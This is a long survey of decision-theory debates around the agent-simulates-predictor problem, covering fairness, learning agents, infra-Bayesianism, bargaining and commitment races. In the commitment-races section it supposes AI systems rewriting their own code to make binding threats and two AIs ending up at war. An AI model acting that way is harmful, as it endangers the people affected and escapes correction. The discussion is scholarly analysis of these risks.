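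Yudkowsky and Soares's example of a clearly unfair problem is a game in which the predictor rewards only agents that choose alphabetically. A LessWrong reader compared ASP to the same kind of game. In both problems, the way an agent decides affects its payoff, but the predictor in ASP rewards any agent that it can tell will one-box, whatever the agent's reasons.

One could therefore call ASP fair for agents that the predictor can understand, since all the one-boxers among them get $1,000,000 and all the two-boxers get $1,000. But almost any problem becomes fair if we exclude enough agents. Even the alphabet game is fair if we consider only agents that choose alphabetically. Slepnev's work on the limited predictor problem suggests widening the definition instead, so that an agent decides how long to think as well as what to do. ASP still isn't fair under the wider definition, because two programs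 can return the same answer in the same time even though it is harder to prove what one of them will do.

Being decision-determined may not be enough to make a problem fair either. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a game that punishes anyone who does the same thing as a copy of a certain FDT agent. The payoff depends only on the player's act, but the FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may win. They think it would be fairer to compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent who has to act differently from a copy of himself. They don't know how to make this substitution in general.

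Schwarz objects that the definition of a fair problem assumes what FDT's supporters want to prove. A defender of CDT will say that even ordinary Newcomb is unfair, because the outcome depends on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control. A defender of EDT will want to say that an outcome depends on behaviour whenever the act is evidence for it. Each theory defines this dependence differently, so which problems are fair depends on the theory.

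In the LessWrong post *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem*, Chris Leong accepted the argument that the ordinary Newcomb problem is fair, but doubted that it extended to a predictor that can make mistakes about agents above a certain level of complexity.

Slepnev agreed that ASP didn't seem fair in spirit. He had defined three basically equivalent classes of fair problem for UDT: single-player games, programs with a halting oracle, and formulas in provability logic. ASP didn't translate into any of them. He had found no such class for ordinary programs and considered the question open.

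Jessica Taylor answered that some formal definitions of fairness do include ASP. She imagined a long series of ASP problems where the predictor is a logical inductor and both parties know what happened in every earlier one. The predictor would eventually learn the agent's policy, whatever the agent's source code, and then only the policy would matter. This version makes ASP fair by giving the predictor a record of the agent's behaviour, which it doesn't have in Drescher's single encounter.

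Wei Dai preferred to call a problem fair if it captures some aspect of a real one, and he thought ASP did because it isolates a difficulty that arises in bargaining. Leong replied that real life can be unfair, and that in some games being too rational gives the other players a reason to eliminate you. Another reader thought some problems were unfair because their predictor was physically impossible, such as one that never makes a mistake. By that standard, ASP, with its weak predictor, is fairer than problems with the usual Omega.

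Dai also asked why anyone would define fairness in a way that excludes a problem that looked solvable. Leong suspected that an agent could do well in ASP only by doing worse elsewhere. Dai disagreed, arguing that if one theory works for problems like ASP and another for the rest, an agent could first work out which kind of problem it faces and then use the right theory.

Demski's results give Leong's suspicion some support. An agent can sort problems in this way only if it recognises ASP before calculating the forecast and the predictor can follow the sorting. Demski's agent meets both conditions when its early stage suits the predictor, but deciding early makes it slower to choose well in other problems. These results don't show that Dai's combined theory is impossible.

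In a comment on *Thoughts from a Two Boxer* (jaek, 2019), the LessWrong contributor Vaniver wrote that where to draw the line between fair and unfair problems was one of his biggest open questions in decision theory.

### The act, the policy and the agent

Some of these disputes arise because people want a decision theory for different purposes. *Coherent Care* describes three aims for the field and relates them to Cole Wyeth's division into action theory, policy theory and agent theory. In ASP, it matters whether we ask for the rational act, the best policy or the best agent to build.

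If we ask which act is best given everything the agent knows, the argument for two-boxing still holds, because the agent knows that the box is empty and that two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Rich one-boxers are no counterexample, because they faced a full box. Someone who favours one-boxing has to say that we are asking the wrong question. Yudkowsky and Soares take this position, since they want the agent to consider what would have been in the box if it had decided differently.

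Before the agent knows the forecast, its best policy is to one-box in a way that the predictor can recognise. A defender of CDT can accept this, just as Parfit accepts that the man should take the drug. To conclude that the agent should still one-box after computing the forecast, we must also assume that it is rational to carry out a policy that was rational to adopt. Gauthier and McClennen accept versions of this principle, and Parfit and Schwarz reject it. ASP can't settle the dispute, because both sides agree about what each act and policy would pay.

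Someone who builds agents can ignore both the fairness of the problem and the rationality of the final act. Suppose she must choose between a simple agent that always one-boxes in ASP, and so gets $1,000,000 there, but earns nothing elsewhere, and a sophisticated agent that gets $1,000 in ASP and an average of $10,000 in other problems. If a fraction r of the problems are like ASP, the simple agent earns more when 999,000r exceeds 10,000(1 − r), that is, when r is above about 1%. The same reasoning would lead her to build an alphabetical agent if she expected enough alphabet games.

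The designer could also change what the agent wants. Schwarz would build a CDT agent that cares about other people and has enough pride to defy blackmailers. He says this agent would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks the problem almost never arises in practice. A designer who did expect her agent to face Drescher's predictor could make it dislike taking the transparent box more than it values the $1,000 inside. The agent would then one-box under CDT, even if it had calculated that the opaque box was empty. The predictor could easily prove this, so the agent would find the million in the opaque box.

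Barnett notes that someone deciding which theory to program into an AI system may dismiss a problem because the system will never face it, but that a theory of ideal rationality can't be defended this way. How much ASP should worry a designer therefore depends on how often weaker parties will be able to predict what the system will do.

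## Repeated rounds and learning agents, 2019–2026

Drescher's agent meets its predictor once. If they meet repeatedly, the predictor can use the agent's past choices, and the agent can learn what its choices lead to. Jessica Taylor had repeated meetings like these in mind when she argued that ASP could be a fair problem. Whether the agent learns to one-box depends on where the forecasts come from and how much the agent cares about later rounds.

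### When the predictor goes by the record

Suppose the predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice, so it fills the opaque box if the agent one-boxed in the previous round and leaves it empty otherwise. Let γ be the agent's discount factor, the value it places today on a dollar received in the next round.

One-boxing costs the agent $1,000 now, whether the box is full or empty, but it puts $1,000,000 in the next round's box, which is worth $1,000,000γ today. One-boxing is therefore better whenever γ exceeds 0.001, which is true even for an agent that values a dollar in the next round at one cent today.

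This agent only has to remember its last act to work out the forecast. It may know that the box is full and still leave the $1,000 behind. Each act causes the next forecast, so ordinary causal reasoning is enough and a CDT agent one-boxes too. The dominance argument still holds within a single round, but it leaves out the million that one-boxing brings in the next round.

The agent needs more patience if the predictor requires a longer record of one-boxing. If the predictor fills the box only after k one-boxings in a row, an agent that starts with no record gets nothing for k rounds and $1,000,000 in each round after that. One-boxing throughout is worth γᵏ × 1,000,000/(1 − γ), and two-boxing throughout is worth 1,000/(1 − γ), so the agent should one-box if γᵏ exceeds 0.001. This requires γ to be above about 0.50 for k = 10 and above about 0.93 for k = 100.

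### A known last round

Now suppose there are ten rounds, both parties know this, and the agent doesn't discount. Against the predictor that copies the last act, the agent one-boxes nine times and two-boxes in the tenth round, when there is no later box to fill. If the first round's box is full, the agent collects $10,001,000.

The agent does far worse against a predictor that reasons about it to predict each round separately. Such a predictor sees that the agent has nothing to gain from one-boxing in round ten, so it leaves that round's box empty whatever the agent did earlier. One-boxing in round nine then brings no reward in round ten, so the agent two-boxes in round nine as well, and the predictor foresees this too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. The agent ends up with $10,000, whereas one that predictably one-boxed every time would have had $10,000,000.

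The argument works only if the agent can identify the last round. If another round follows with probability c, and the predictor copies the agent's last act, one-boxing is the better choice when c × γ exceeds 0.001, so even a small chance of another round is enough to favor it.

### What a learner finds out

So far the agent has known the predictor's rule. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher associated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks decision theorists are wrong to take such knowledge for granted. In the comments on Finnveden's *Formalising decision theory is hard* (2019), she argued that realistic agents have to learn everything they know, and that a type of model means little until someone has explained how an agent could learn one.

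She said that any reinforcement learning algorithm, which adjusts its behaviour to the rewards it receives, will end up one-boxing in repeated Newcomb because that brings the money. The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to be there. This belief is physically false, but it correctly predicts the agent's rewards.

Her claim holds if the forecast matches every act, including those the agent tries at random. But the predictor might know only the probability p that the agent one-boxes, and fill the box with that probability. A learner that keeps a running average of the payoff from each act then finds two-boxing $1,000 better and does it more often, so p falls, much as it did for Garrabrant's exploring agents.

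*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) cites a general result of this kind by James Bell and colleagues (2021). Learners that estimate the value of each act can settle only on "ratifiable" policies, and may never reach the best policy. A policy is ratifiable if it still looks best to an agent that assumes it is following that policy. In the example above, two-boxing is ratifiable and one-boxing is not.

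Kosoy acknowledged the difference later in the discussion, noting that perfect forecasts require either an agent that doesn't randomise or a predictor that can see the agent's random bits. She considered a predictor that responds to probabilities a harder case, because the agent can hardly learn such a rule from experience.

### Kosoy and Demski on the weak predictor

Abram Demski asked her what her learning agent would do in a repeated ASP where the predictor is much slower than the agent and learns roughly as a logical inductor does. He feared that the agent would settle on two-boxing or never settle. While it two-boxed, it would be drawn to a model in which one-boxing brings the million, but once it one-boxed, it would prefer a model in which the forecast stays fixed and two-boxing adds $1,000.

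In Kosoy's answer, the agent converges to one-boxing if the predictor learns from the agent's past choices, and to two-boxing if the predictor only analyses the agent's source code and ignores its choices. In the first case, the predictor's weakness even helps, because the agent can represent the whole predictor among its hypotheses and see that enough one-boxing will make the predictor fill the box.

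Kosoy didn't regard the second outcome as a clear failure. She had once joked about a "predictor" that was a one-line program that always defects, with a comment explaining that it defects only because it knows the other player will. Nobody should cooperate with that program, and she suspected that weak predictors in general might lead to similar absurdities. Demski agreed that some predictors are too weak for an agent to care about. He was willing to stop requiring a good theory to handle the purely logical versions of ASP, as long as it still had to handle the versions with learning.

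He then described an agent that meets a learning predictor so rarely that it gives the next encounter almost no weight. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 a day and at least 688 days between encounters, γ is below 0.001. In each encounter this agent prefers to two-box, but it would also prefer to have been an agent that predictably one-boxes, and it would gladly bind itself to one-box next time.

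Kosoy replied that the agent should two-box, since it "prefers sacrificing the future for short term gain". With future rewards discounted at its own rate, it does better than any agent that one-boxes in some of the rounds. If it could make a commitment that the predictor could see, it would take both boxes today and commit to one-boxing next time. She was more interested in how agents behave as the discount factor γ approaches 1, because an agent that starts out ignorant and discounts steeply has no time to learn.

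Demski thought this misidentified the cause. Suppose both parties can think for a while before the first round, and the predictor is good enough to be right even then. A one-boxing agent would get more money in that first round, so how much an agent values the future is irrelevant. The same applies to the last encounter an agent expects to have. No future reward gives it a reason to one-box, the predictor can easily see this, and the agent loses the million. He conceded that Kosoy was right about steep discounting if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random.

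Kosoy doubted that a predictor much weaker than the agent could be reliable in the first round, since the agent could compute the forecast and do the opposite. Demski answered that the agent could do this but had no particular motive to. An agent that computes the forecast before deciding does have a motive, because two-boxing after a forecast of one-boxing earns it an extra $1,000. Demski's answer is right for an agent that decides before computing the forecast, which is the kind Demski went on to propose.

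Demski pointed out that an agent that spends all its time calculating and chooses only at the end can't make itself predictable to a slower predictor. But it could choose its act early and go on refining its probabilities afterwards, and a slow predictor can follow the early steps. To learn when this is worthwhile, the agent could spend the first part of its thinking time practising on smaller, randomly chosen problems of the same sort, treating each as a separate game and trying only to maximise its score there. If deciding early tends to raise its score in games with a slow predictor, the agent can notice the trend and apply it to the current game, even if it will never meet this predictor again. Demski admitted that it might notice too late, in which case two-boxing is probably the best it can do.

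Kosoy's question of how the agent knows that the predictor is reliable also applies here. She suggested that the agent might learn this from meeting many predictors in turn, but then it would also learn that one-boxing brings the million. Demski's practice games give the agent similar experience within its own reasoning. He described how an agent might learn to decide early but did not prove that it would learn in time.

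### Planning for the worst case

Kosoy found early commitment reasonable and sketched how an agent of her own design could learn to commit early. She and Alex Appel later developed that design into infra-Bayesianism, which she explained in an interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

Each of an ordinary Bayesian learner's hypotheses assigns a probability to everything it might observe. Guarantees that the learner will learn well generally assume that one of its hypotheses is true, which is unrealistic when the world is more complicated than the learner. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions that share some property. For a sequence of bits, the hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0, leaving the odd-numbered bits unconstrained. The agent values a policy at its lowest expected payoff under any distribution in the set, and picks the policy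 with the highest value. It can also assign ordinary probabilities to several such hypotheses and learn which of them hold.

In 2019, Kosoy gave a repeated version of the scandal letter, with termites in place of the scandal. In the terms used earlier, one hypothesis is that the scandal happens with probability 0.4% regardless of letters and payments. An agent that refuses to pay is then guaranteed an average loss of no more than $0.6 million a round. Another hypothesis, that paying prevents the scandal, also fits everything the agent observes. But it leaves open whether a letter will arrive, and without a letter the worst case is a scandal every round, at $150 million each. The agent therefore relies on the first hypothesis and refuses to pay, as the best policy requires.

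Her model of a weak predictor, which she described as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, works the same way. Translated into boxes, each round goes as follows:

1. The predictor sees the agent's internal state, including any random bits, and knows the rest of its code.
2. It tries to simulate the agent. It succeeds unless the agent runs a program too expensive for the predictor to run. If the simulation fails, it might assume two-boxing.
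3. It fills the box or leaves it empty, and the agent chooses.

The agent can learn the hypothesis "if I run no expensive programs and one-box, the box is full", which guarantees it $1,000,000 a round. It can also learn exactly which forecast follows from each of its internal states, effectively simulating the predictor. But it doesn't learn from this which state it will be in, so this knowledge alone guarantees only $1,000. If the agent can't exploit the predictor for more than $1,000,000, it converges to one-boxing. Once it has learned to one-box, a known last round makes no difference, because each forecast depends on what the agent does in that same round.

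This sketch deals directly with a predictor weaker than the agent, but in an easier setting than Drescher's. The agent has many rounds in which to learn, the predictor simulates the agent instead of reasoning about it, and the agent wins by leaving its extra computing power unused. Leaving that power unused matters in Drescher's modified ASP because the agent there must submit a complete simulation of the predictor. Running that simulation takes as much computing as the predictor uses, so the predictor couldn't finish simulating an agent that ran it, and the helpful hypothesis would no longer apply.

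### Making false forecasts impossible

Infra-Bayesianism has another method for Newcomb's problem itself. A learner's hypotheses normally describe which observations follow which acts, so they cannot express a statement like "the predictor knows my policy". Kosoy and Appel instead use a hypothesis under which the predictor can forecast anything, but the agent receives an infinite reward if its act ever proves a forecast wrong. With a reliable predictor this never happens, so nothing the agent sees contradicts the hypothesis. *Belief functions and decision theory*, a post in the series that presents the theory, calls the infinite reward Nirvana.

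| | Forecast: one-boxing | Forecast: two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent one-boxes | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Agent two-boxes | infinite | $1,000 | $1,000 |

An agent that plans for the worst case can ignore the infinite entries, so it compares $1,000,000 with $1,000 and one-boxes. According to a comment on *Infra-Bayesianism distillation*, it acts in this problem like an EDT agent that gives no credence to wrong forecasts. The two agents differ in other problems. Kosoy later found a less artificial formulation, in which a false forecast leads to an empty set of possibilities. The minimum over an empty set is infinite by convention, so a false forecast counts as impossible.

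The method needs a condition that Kosoy and Appel call pseudocausality, which means that what happens to the agent must not depend on what it would do in a situation that has probability zero. Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the scandal letter all meet this condition, but the transparent-box problem with a perfect predictor does not. The predictor might wrongly forecast that the agent would take both boxes if it saw the million, and so leave the box empty. Because the agent then never sees a full box, it cannot prove the forecast wrong, and its worst case is $1,000 whatever it intends to do.

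Adding a little noise fixes this. If the box is sometimes full by accident, a false forecast has some chance of being exposed. Exposure would bring an infinite reward, so any positive chance of it is enough to remove the false forecast from the worst case. The agent can produce a similar effect by making its acts slightly random, although Kosoy called this solution a little "hacky".

None of this solves ASP for the agent. In the interview, Kosoy argued that an agent can't predict whatever is predicting it, because that would lead to a paradox. This is partly why she wanted hypotheses that leave much of the world unspecified. But in ASP the agent and the predictor each predict the other, which is possible because the predictor reasons about the agent without running it.

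The Nirvana hypothesis also leads to a bad policy for an agent that computes the forecast before acting. Under that hypothesis, the agent's best policy is to do the opposite of the forecast it computes, since this makes every forecast false and every payoff infinite. The actual payoff would be $1,001,000 if a weak predictor had forecast one-boxing and nothing if it had forecast two-boxing. The agent would discover that the hypothesis was false but wouldn't have found a reason to one-box.

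*Belief functions and decision theory* states a theorem that the method picks the same policy as UDT when only one environment, which may depend on the agent's policy, is possible. The post calls its treatment of individual puzzles "cheating, in a sense", because it assumes that the agent already has the right hypothesis. To study learning, it defines an agent's regret under a hypothesis as the worst-case value of the best policy minus that of the policy the agent follows. A set of hypotheses is learnable if some way of choosing policies makes the regret on each of them shrink to zero as the discount factor γ approaches 1. The definition therefore gives no guarantee for Demski's agent that discounts steeply or has only one encounter.

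*Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* formalises repeated versions of several such puzzles, including ordinary, transparent and noisy Newcomb problems, the scandal letter and counterfactual mugging. Each of these problems specifies how reliable the predictor is, whereas in ASP that depends on how the agent reasons.

### An implementation in 2026

Aryal and colleagues built what they present as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learner, for small problems with a finite number of outcomes. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds $10 or nothing. The predictor reads the probability p with which the agent one-boxes. If its accuracy is α, it forecasts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). The agent's average payoff is $10 times this probability, plus $1 × (1 − p) from taking both boxes. Raising p increases the payoff if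 10(2α − 1) > 1, or α > 0.55.

The program one-boxed above that accuracy and two-boxed below it, in results averaged over 1,000 episodes. This confirms that it compares policies correctly, including against the kind of predictor that misleads learners who average the payoff of each act. But the program received the full table of payoffs and the predictor's accuracy in advance, so it had nothing to learn. The predictor also had direct access to the program's policy, so the experiment doesn't test a predictor that must work out the policy with less computing power than the agent.

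Another of their experiments measures how much an agent loses by planning for the worst case. One of two slot machines gives higher rewards, but in "risky" worlds it occasionally takes 1,000 points from the player. When 99% of worlds were risky and an ordinary Bayesian learner wrongly believed that 1% were, its median loss relative to perfect play was 609.6 points, against 9.6 for the infra-Bayesian agent. When only 1% were risky, the infra-Bayesian agent's median loss was 39.6 points, against 0.4 for a correctly informed Bayesian. Planning for the worst case helps most when the agent has no trustworthy probabilities.

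### Agents that predict themselves

In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) keep ordinary Bayesian probabilities but change what the agent predicts. A standard Bayesian learner predicts how its environment will respond to its acts. Their "embedded" agent also predicts its own acts, using hypotheses that each describe a whole universe, including the agent.

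This lets the agent treat its choice as evidence. If it has an identical twin in the prisoner's dilemma, it expects the twin to make the same choice, so it cooperates. The twin doesn't have to be exact, because the agent can learn from experience how closely others resemble it. An agent that starts out considering simpler universes more likely will tend to expect others to resemble it, because a universe whose inhabitants share a design takes less information to describe.

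The guarantees depend on what Meulemans and colleagues call a grain of truth, which means that the agent's hypotheses include the universe it lives in. This is hard to arrange when several agents must each include the others in their hypotheses. Meulemans and colleagues do it with reflective oracles, idealised devices that answer questions about programs which may consult the same device. If the condition holds, the agents' predictions become accurate and their behaviour approaches an equilibrium in which each agent acts optimally given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how its acts are correlated with those of others.

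These results concern agents that can model one another, and they don't solve the case where the predictor is weaker than the agent. In ASP, predicting its own acts would help an agent only while it was still uncertain of the forecast, when expecting that it will probably one-box is evidence that the box is full. Meulemans and colleagues' agent reasons by EDT, so once it had computed the forecast, it would take both boxes like any other EDT agent.

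## When both sides can commit: bargaining and the cost of deciding early, 2011–2026

In the versions of ASP described so far, the predictor gains nothing from its forecast. When the weaker party also wants money, it can use what it knows about the agent to take a larger share. Soares and Fallenstein describe such a game, which they credit to Slepnev's 2011 post on ASP.

A human and a UDT agent each write down an integer from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives their own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The agent can simulate the human completely, while the human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor. The human writes 9, expecting the agent to foresee this and choose the number that earns it the most. The agent does foresee it and writes 1, because any higher number would leave it with nothing.

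When the agent foresees that the human will write h, it writes 10 − h, so the human can choose the split. He writes 9 rather than 10 because if he wrote 10, the agent would get nothing whatever it did and would have no particular reason to write 0.

Like Drescher's predictor, the human can't run the agent but knows how it responds to whatever it works out. In ASP the agent takes both boxes whatever the forecast is, and here it accepts any demand up to 9. In both cases the agent chooses the best act available given what it has computed, and the other party has already taken this into account. Soares and Fallenstein compare the human's position to a "first mover advantage" and find it unsatisfactory that greater predictive power can harm an agent.

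### What refusing is worth

Suppose the agent's policy is instead to write 10 − h if h is 5 or less, and 5 if h is higher. A human who foresees this gets $5 by writing 5 and nothing by writing more, so he writes 5 and they split the money evenly. If he doesn't foresee it and writes 9, both get nothing, and the agent is $1 worse off than if it had given way. If the human foresees the policy with probability p and otherwise writes 9, the policy earns the agent an average of $5p, while always giving way earns it $1. The policy is therefore better if p is above 20%.

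But an agent that only wants money can do better than an even split. If it refuses every demand above 1, a human who foresees this writes 1, and the agent takes 9. An agent that picks its policy by expected payoff alone will therefore make the same demand the human made.

The Ultimatum Game, a standard bargaining problem, has a similar structure. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) describes a single round in which one player proposes a split of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. A proposer who is sure that the other will accept anything above zero can offer almost nothing. If he is sure that the other will refuse anything below $9, he does best to offer $9. In both games, a player does well if the other treats that player's behaviour as fixed and adapts to it.

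### When both insist on nine

Now let both players choose policies. Each can commit to 9 before working out what the other will write, or wait, work it out and reply. Two players who commit have asked for $18 between them, so they get nothing. Suppose that two players who both wait end up splitting the money evenly. One player's payoffs are then:

| | Other player commits to 9 | Other player waits |
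|---|---|---|
| Player commits to 9 | $0 | $9 |
| Player waits | $1 | $5 |

This is a form of the game of chicken. If the other player commits with probability q, committing is worth 9(1 − q) and waiting is worth q + 5(1 − q), or 5 − 4q. Committing is better whenever q is below 80%, so a player should commit even if it thinks the other will probably do the same. If both players commit 80% of the time, neither can gain by changing how often it commits. Both then commit in 64% of games, and each averages $1.80, compared with $5 if both waited.

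Two copies of the same UDT program could avoid this, because each would infer that the other must make the same choice, and $5 is better than nothing. The choices of a human and a program aren't linked in this way, and neither are those of two programs that different people wrote for different purposes.

### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019) named the general problem in *The Commitment Races problem*. He considers agents that choose acts only for their expected consequences and don't care how they came to face their options. Such agents will make threats they expect to work and give in to threats they believe. Concern for reputation usually restrains them. For example, they won't give a schoolyard bully their lunch money if that would invite much more bullying later. But if the stakes are high enough, or reputation matters little enough, the agent that commits first can largely control what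 the other does, so both want to commit as soon as possible.

Which agent goes "first" depends on how much each has learned about the other when it chooses, not on clock time. In the number game, the agent could write its number an hour before the human and still be second, because it had worked out his number before choosing its own. Kokotajlo adds that becoming updateless is like making many commitments at once, so his agents have a strong incentive to do that early too.

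The worst outcome comes when two agents each commit without knowing about the other's commitment, like two drivers in a game of chicken who both throw their steering wheels out of the window. In Kokotajlo's more detailed example, two AI systems each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One thinks anyone who demands more than the Nash bargaining solution is a bully, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they end up at war.

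The two solutions are standard definitions of a fair bargain, but they can conflict. Suppose two agents divide $10, but the second can't keep more than $5. The Nash solution maximises the product of their gains, which gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could get. The first could get at most $10 and the second $5, so they receive two thirds of those amounts, $6.67 and $3.33. Suppose the first agent insists on $6.67 and the second on $5. Each considers its own demand fair and the other's bullying, but the demands add up to $11.67, more than the $10 available, so neither gets anything.

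One objection is that intelligent agents would see this coming and choose better commitments. Kokotajlo answers that the race makes them commit before they have thought enough to choose well. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by moving a little earlier than the others. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that people are bad at binding themselves. As a toddler, a friend of his used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, but fortunately she couldn't commit to it. Kokotajlo once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad that he couldn't bind himself to it. An AI system could make such commitments by changing its code.

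He was not sure the problem was big, though in a note added in September 2020 he called it one of the most important things to be thinking about. Some later work looks for ways to make a clash less harmful instead of preventing it. In April 2026 the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, published an agenda on "safe Pareto improvements". These are changes to how parties bargain that leave no party worse off than it would have been without them, however the bargaining would have gone.

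### Why choosing policies doesn't bring agents together

Demski had reached a similar view of UDT by 2019, two years after he published his algorithm for early policy selection. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* describes a UDT agent as wanting the option of moving first in every game. This is a great advantage against agents that adapt to what they learn. In chicken, for example, a UDT agent can bully them or make it pointless for them to bully it. But when two UDT agents meet, they enter what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each tries to settle its policy before the other does, and each wants to know how the other will respond without first letting that knowledge influence it.

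The race also makes each agent's task harder. The number game has 11 numbers to choose from, but 11¹¹ (about 285 billion) policies that assign a reply to each number the opponent might write. An agent that wants others to adapt to its policy has to choose from this larger set sooner, and by a method simple enough for others to follow.

Demski compares UDT with moral theories in which people choose rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what position they will occupy. A UDT agent can coordinate with itself this way because its choices in different situations all start from the same beliefs, but two agents may start from different ones. People have broadly similar beliefs because they have spent a long time learning about the same world, and agents that set aside what they have learned lose this source of shared beliefs.

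Players usually learn what to expect of each other from experience, by playing a game many times or imagining doing so. UDT agents that decide before they look can't use this experience. But once players treat a game as repeated, a standard result called the folk theorem implies that a great many patterns of behaviour can be stable, including some that are very bad for everyone. The players then need some way to settle on a good one.

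Demski sees a connection with logical uncertainty here. An agent that thinks longer about its opponent learns something, even if it observes nothing new. Under UDT, it should choose its policy before learning, but its beliefs before it has thought are too poor to choose well. He names ASP as a simple problem that seems to involve both difficulties. The agent in ASP loses because it uses what it has worked out about the predictor, but two agents that refuse to use such knowledge may fail to coordinate.

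He also suggests that agents which reason by proof may in effect be learning. One example is the program that cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma exactly when it can prove that its opponent will. Logicians can calculate what this program does in stages that resemble the rounds of a repeated game. At each stage, "It is provable that the opponent cooperates" counts as true if the opponent has cooperated at every earlier stage. The program therefore behaves like a player who cooperates until the opponent first defects, and never again. Demski was not confident in the comparison.

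A reader who thought that proof-based agents could handle the game of chicken proposed one that looks for proofs that an act will bring at least a certain payoff, then takes the act with the highest guaranteed payoff. It swerves against a driver who is certain to go straight. Another reader asked what a human should do if the agent could simulate him. That reader would go straight, because the agent would find this out and swerve. The first reader replied that the human can count on this only by assuming that the agent's proof system is consistent, which the agent can't prove for itself. In that respect the human can predict the agent better than it can predict itself, an advantage that Slepnev's predictor in ASP also had.

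Slepnev doubted that the general problem had a solution. He thought no player could be best at games with several players, because which player does best depends on who else is playing. In the number game, for example, the best reply to someone who always writes 9 is 1, to someone who refuses unequal demands is 5, and to someone who always gives way is 9. Demski replied that he was not looking for a best player. He wanted a theory that handles other agents with the same reasoning it uses for everything else, and UDT had not provided one.

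### What to learn before committing

Martín Soto, who worked with Demski on an updateless agent built from logical inductors, argued in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) that a better definition of updatelessness can't remove this conflict. He says that an agent that lets its act depend on a piece of information can respond better to the situation it ends up in, but others who foresee the dependence may exploit it. Ignoring the information prevents this, but the agent then has to rely on what it believed earlier.

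Suppose an agent in the number game initially thinks there is a 50% chance that the other player will commit to 9. Committing is then worth $4.50 on average and waiting is worth $3, so the agent commits. If the other player starts with the same guess, it also commits, and both get nothing even though each acted correctly on its early beliefs. A little more thought might have shown the agent that the other was about to commit, but the agent would then have given way and received $1, the outcome it was trying to avoid by deciding early.

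Soto argues that learning everything first and then choosing which facts to use doesn't help, because that choice would itself depend on what the agent had learned, and others could exploit that.

Yudkowsky objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information. In his view, such an agent can learn anything safely because it responds to each fact in the way its past self would have wanted. Information should harm it only if some perverse agent punishes it for knowing something, and the punisher ought to lose by doing so. Soto agreed that an updateless agent can know a fact without acting on it, but he argued that no rule can settle which facts should affect its acts for every set of starting beliefs. Two agents that start with different beliefs may each follow the policy they judge best and still clash.

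Soto also disputed the idea that very intelligent agents would surely find a way to cooperate. More intelligence helps an agent with a task of fixed difficulty, such as beating a human at the board game Go, but not with beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves at the same rate. He thought bargaining was more like playing against the copy. Smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate, but also better ways to get a little more than their share. He saw no convincing reason to expect the first effect to outweigh the second, though his argument doesn't rule it out.

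One commenter proposed that an agent set aside its observations but always use the results of its own calculations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking, so it has no reason to rush into a commitment. But the original UDT agent loses the million in ASP because it follows this rule, and it would write 1 in the number game. The commenter accepted that the rule gives up some value, but suggested that an agent could recover part of it, for example by building a second agent to act on its behalf. Soto answered that the agent would have to decide on any such commitment early, before it had thought enough to choose a good one. He also doubted that all other agents would give up the advantages of committing before they calculate.

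Under another proposal, an agent facing someone who has already committed would refuse to yield just often enough to make him regret it. In chicken, the agent would sometimes go straight. In the number game, an agent that foresees a demand of 9 could write 1 with probability 55% and a higher number otherwise. The human would then average 0.55 × $9 = $4.95, slightly less than he would get from an even split. The agent would average 55 cents, whereas it would get nothing by always refusing. Against a demand of 6, it could write 4 with probability 83%, so that the human averages $4.98 and the agent $3.32. Players who disagree only slightly about what is fair would therefore lose little. But the method deters the human only if he foresees it. Soto asked why the other player would accept the agent's idea of fairness instead of punishing any idea too far from its own. Whether it did would again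 depend on what each player believed at the start.

A commenter who appears to be Slepnev thought that updatelessness was not to blame. The commenter argued that people want something from decision theory that it can provide only in simple single-player cases, and that they should accept that multiplayer games won't reduce to those cases. Soto largely agreed that the obstacle lies in multiplayer games, at least as people now model them, but added that practical measures suited to the situations agents really face might still greatly reduce the problem.

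### Would an agent keep its own way of deciding?

An agent that can rewrite its own code may not stick to the policy it started with. McClennen's resolute agent keeps to its plan by resolve, but a program needs some reason not to rewrite its plan. Soares and Fallenstein showed the opposite problem in CDT agents, which fail to make changes that would help them. In a variant of their blackmail case, a blackmailer with a computer virus copies the agent's original source code. The agent can then modify itself before he decides whether to release the virus.

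A CDT agent doesn't change itself into one that refuses to pay. The blackmailer bases his forecast on the old copy, and the agent can't causally affect that copy now. If the copy would pay, the blackmailer will release the virus anyway, and refusing would cost the agent an extra $50 million. Depending on how it draws the causal graph, the agent might even pay $49 million to prevent the change. The blackmailer foresees this and releases the virus. A CDT agent will prepare itself for problems that begin after it has the chance to change, but not for those that began earlier. A UDT agent recognizes that the copy will reach the same decision, so it refuses, and the blackmailer never releases the virus.

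Demski and colleagues looked for conditions under which an updateless agent would have no reason to change its own decision procedure. They present three results, which they call mathematical sketches.

The first concerns UDT 1.1, which chooses a whole policy at once. It assumes that the payoff depends only on the agent's outward behaviour. For every policy that includes editing the code, another produces the same behaviour without editing. The two therefore have the same value, and the agent never strictly prefers to edit itself. This follows almost immediately from the assumption and doesn't show whether the policy is wise. An agent that always writes 9 may see no reason to change, yet do badly when it meets another agent that always writes 9.

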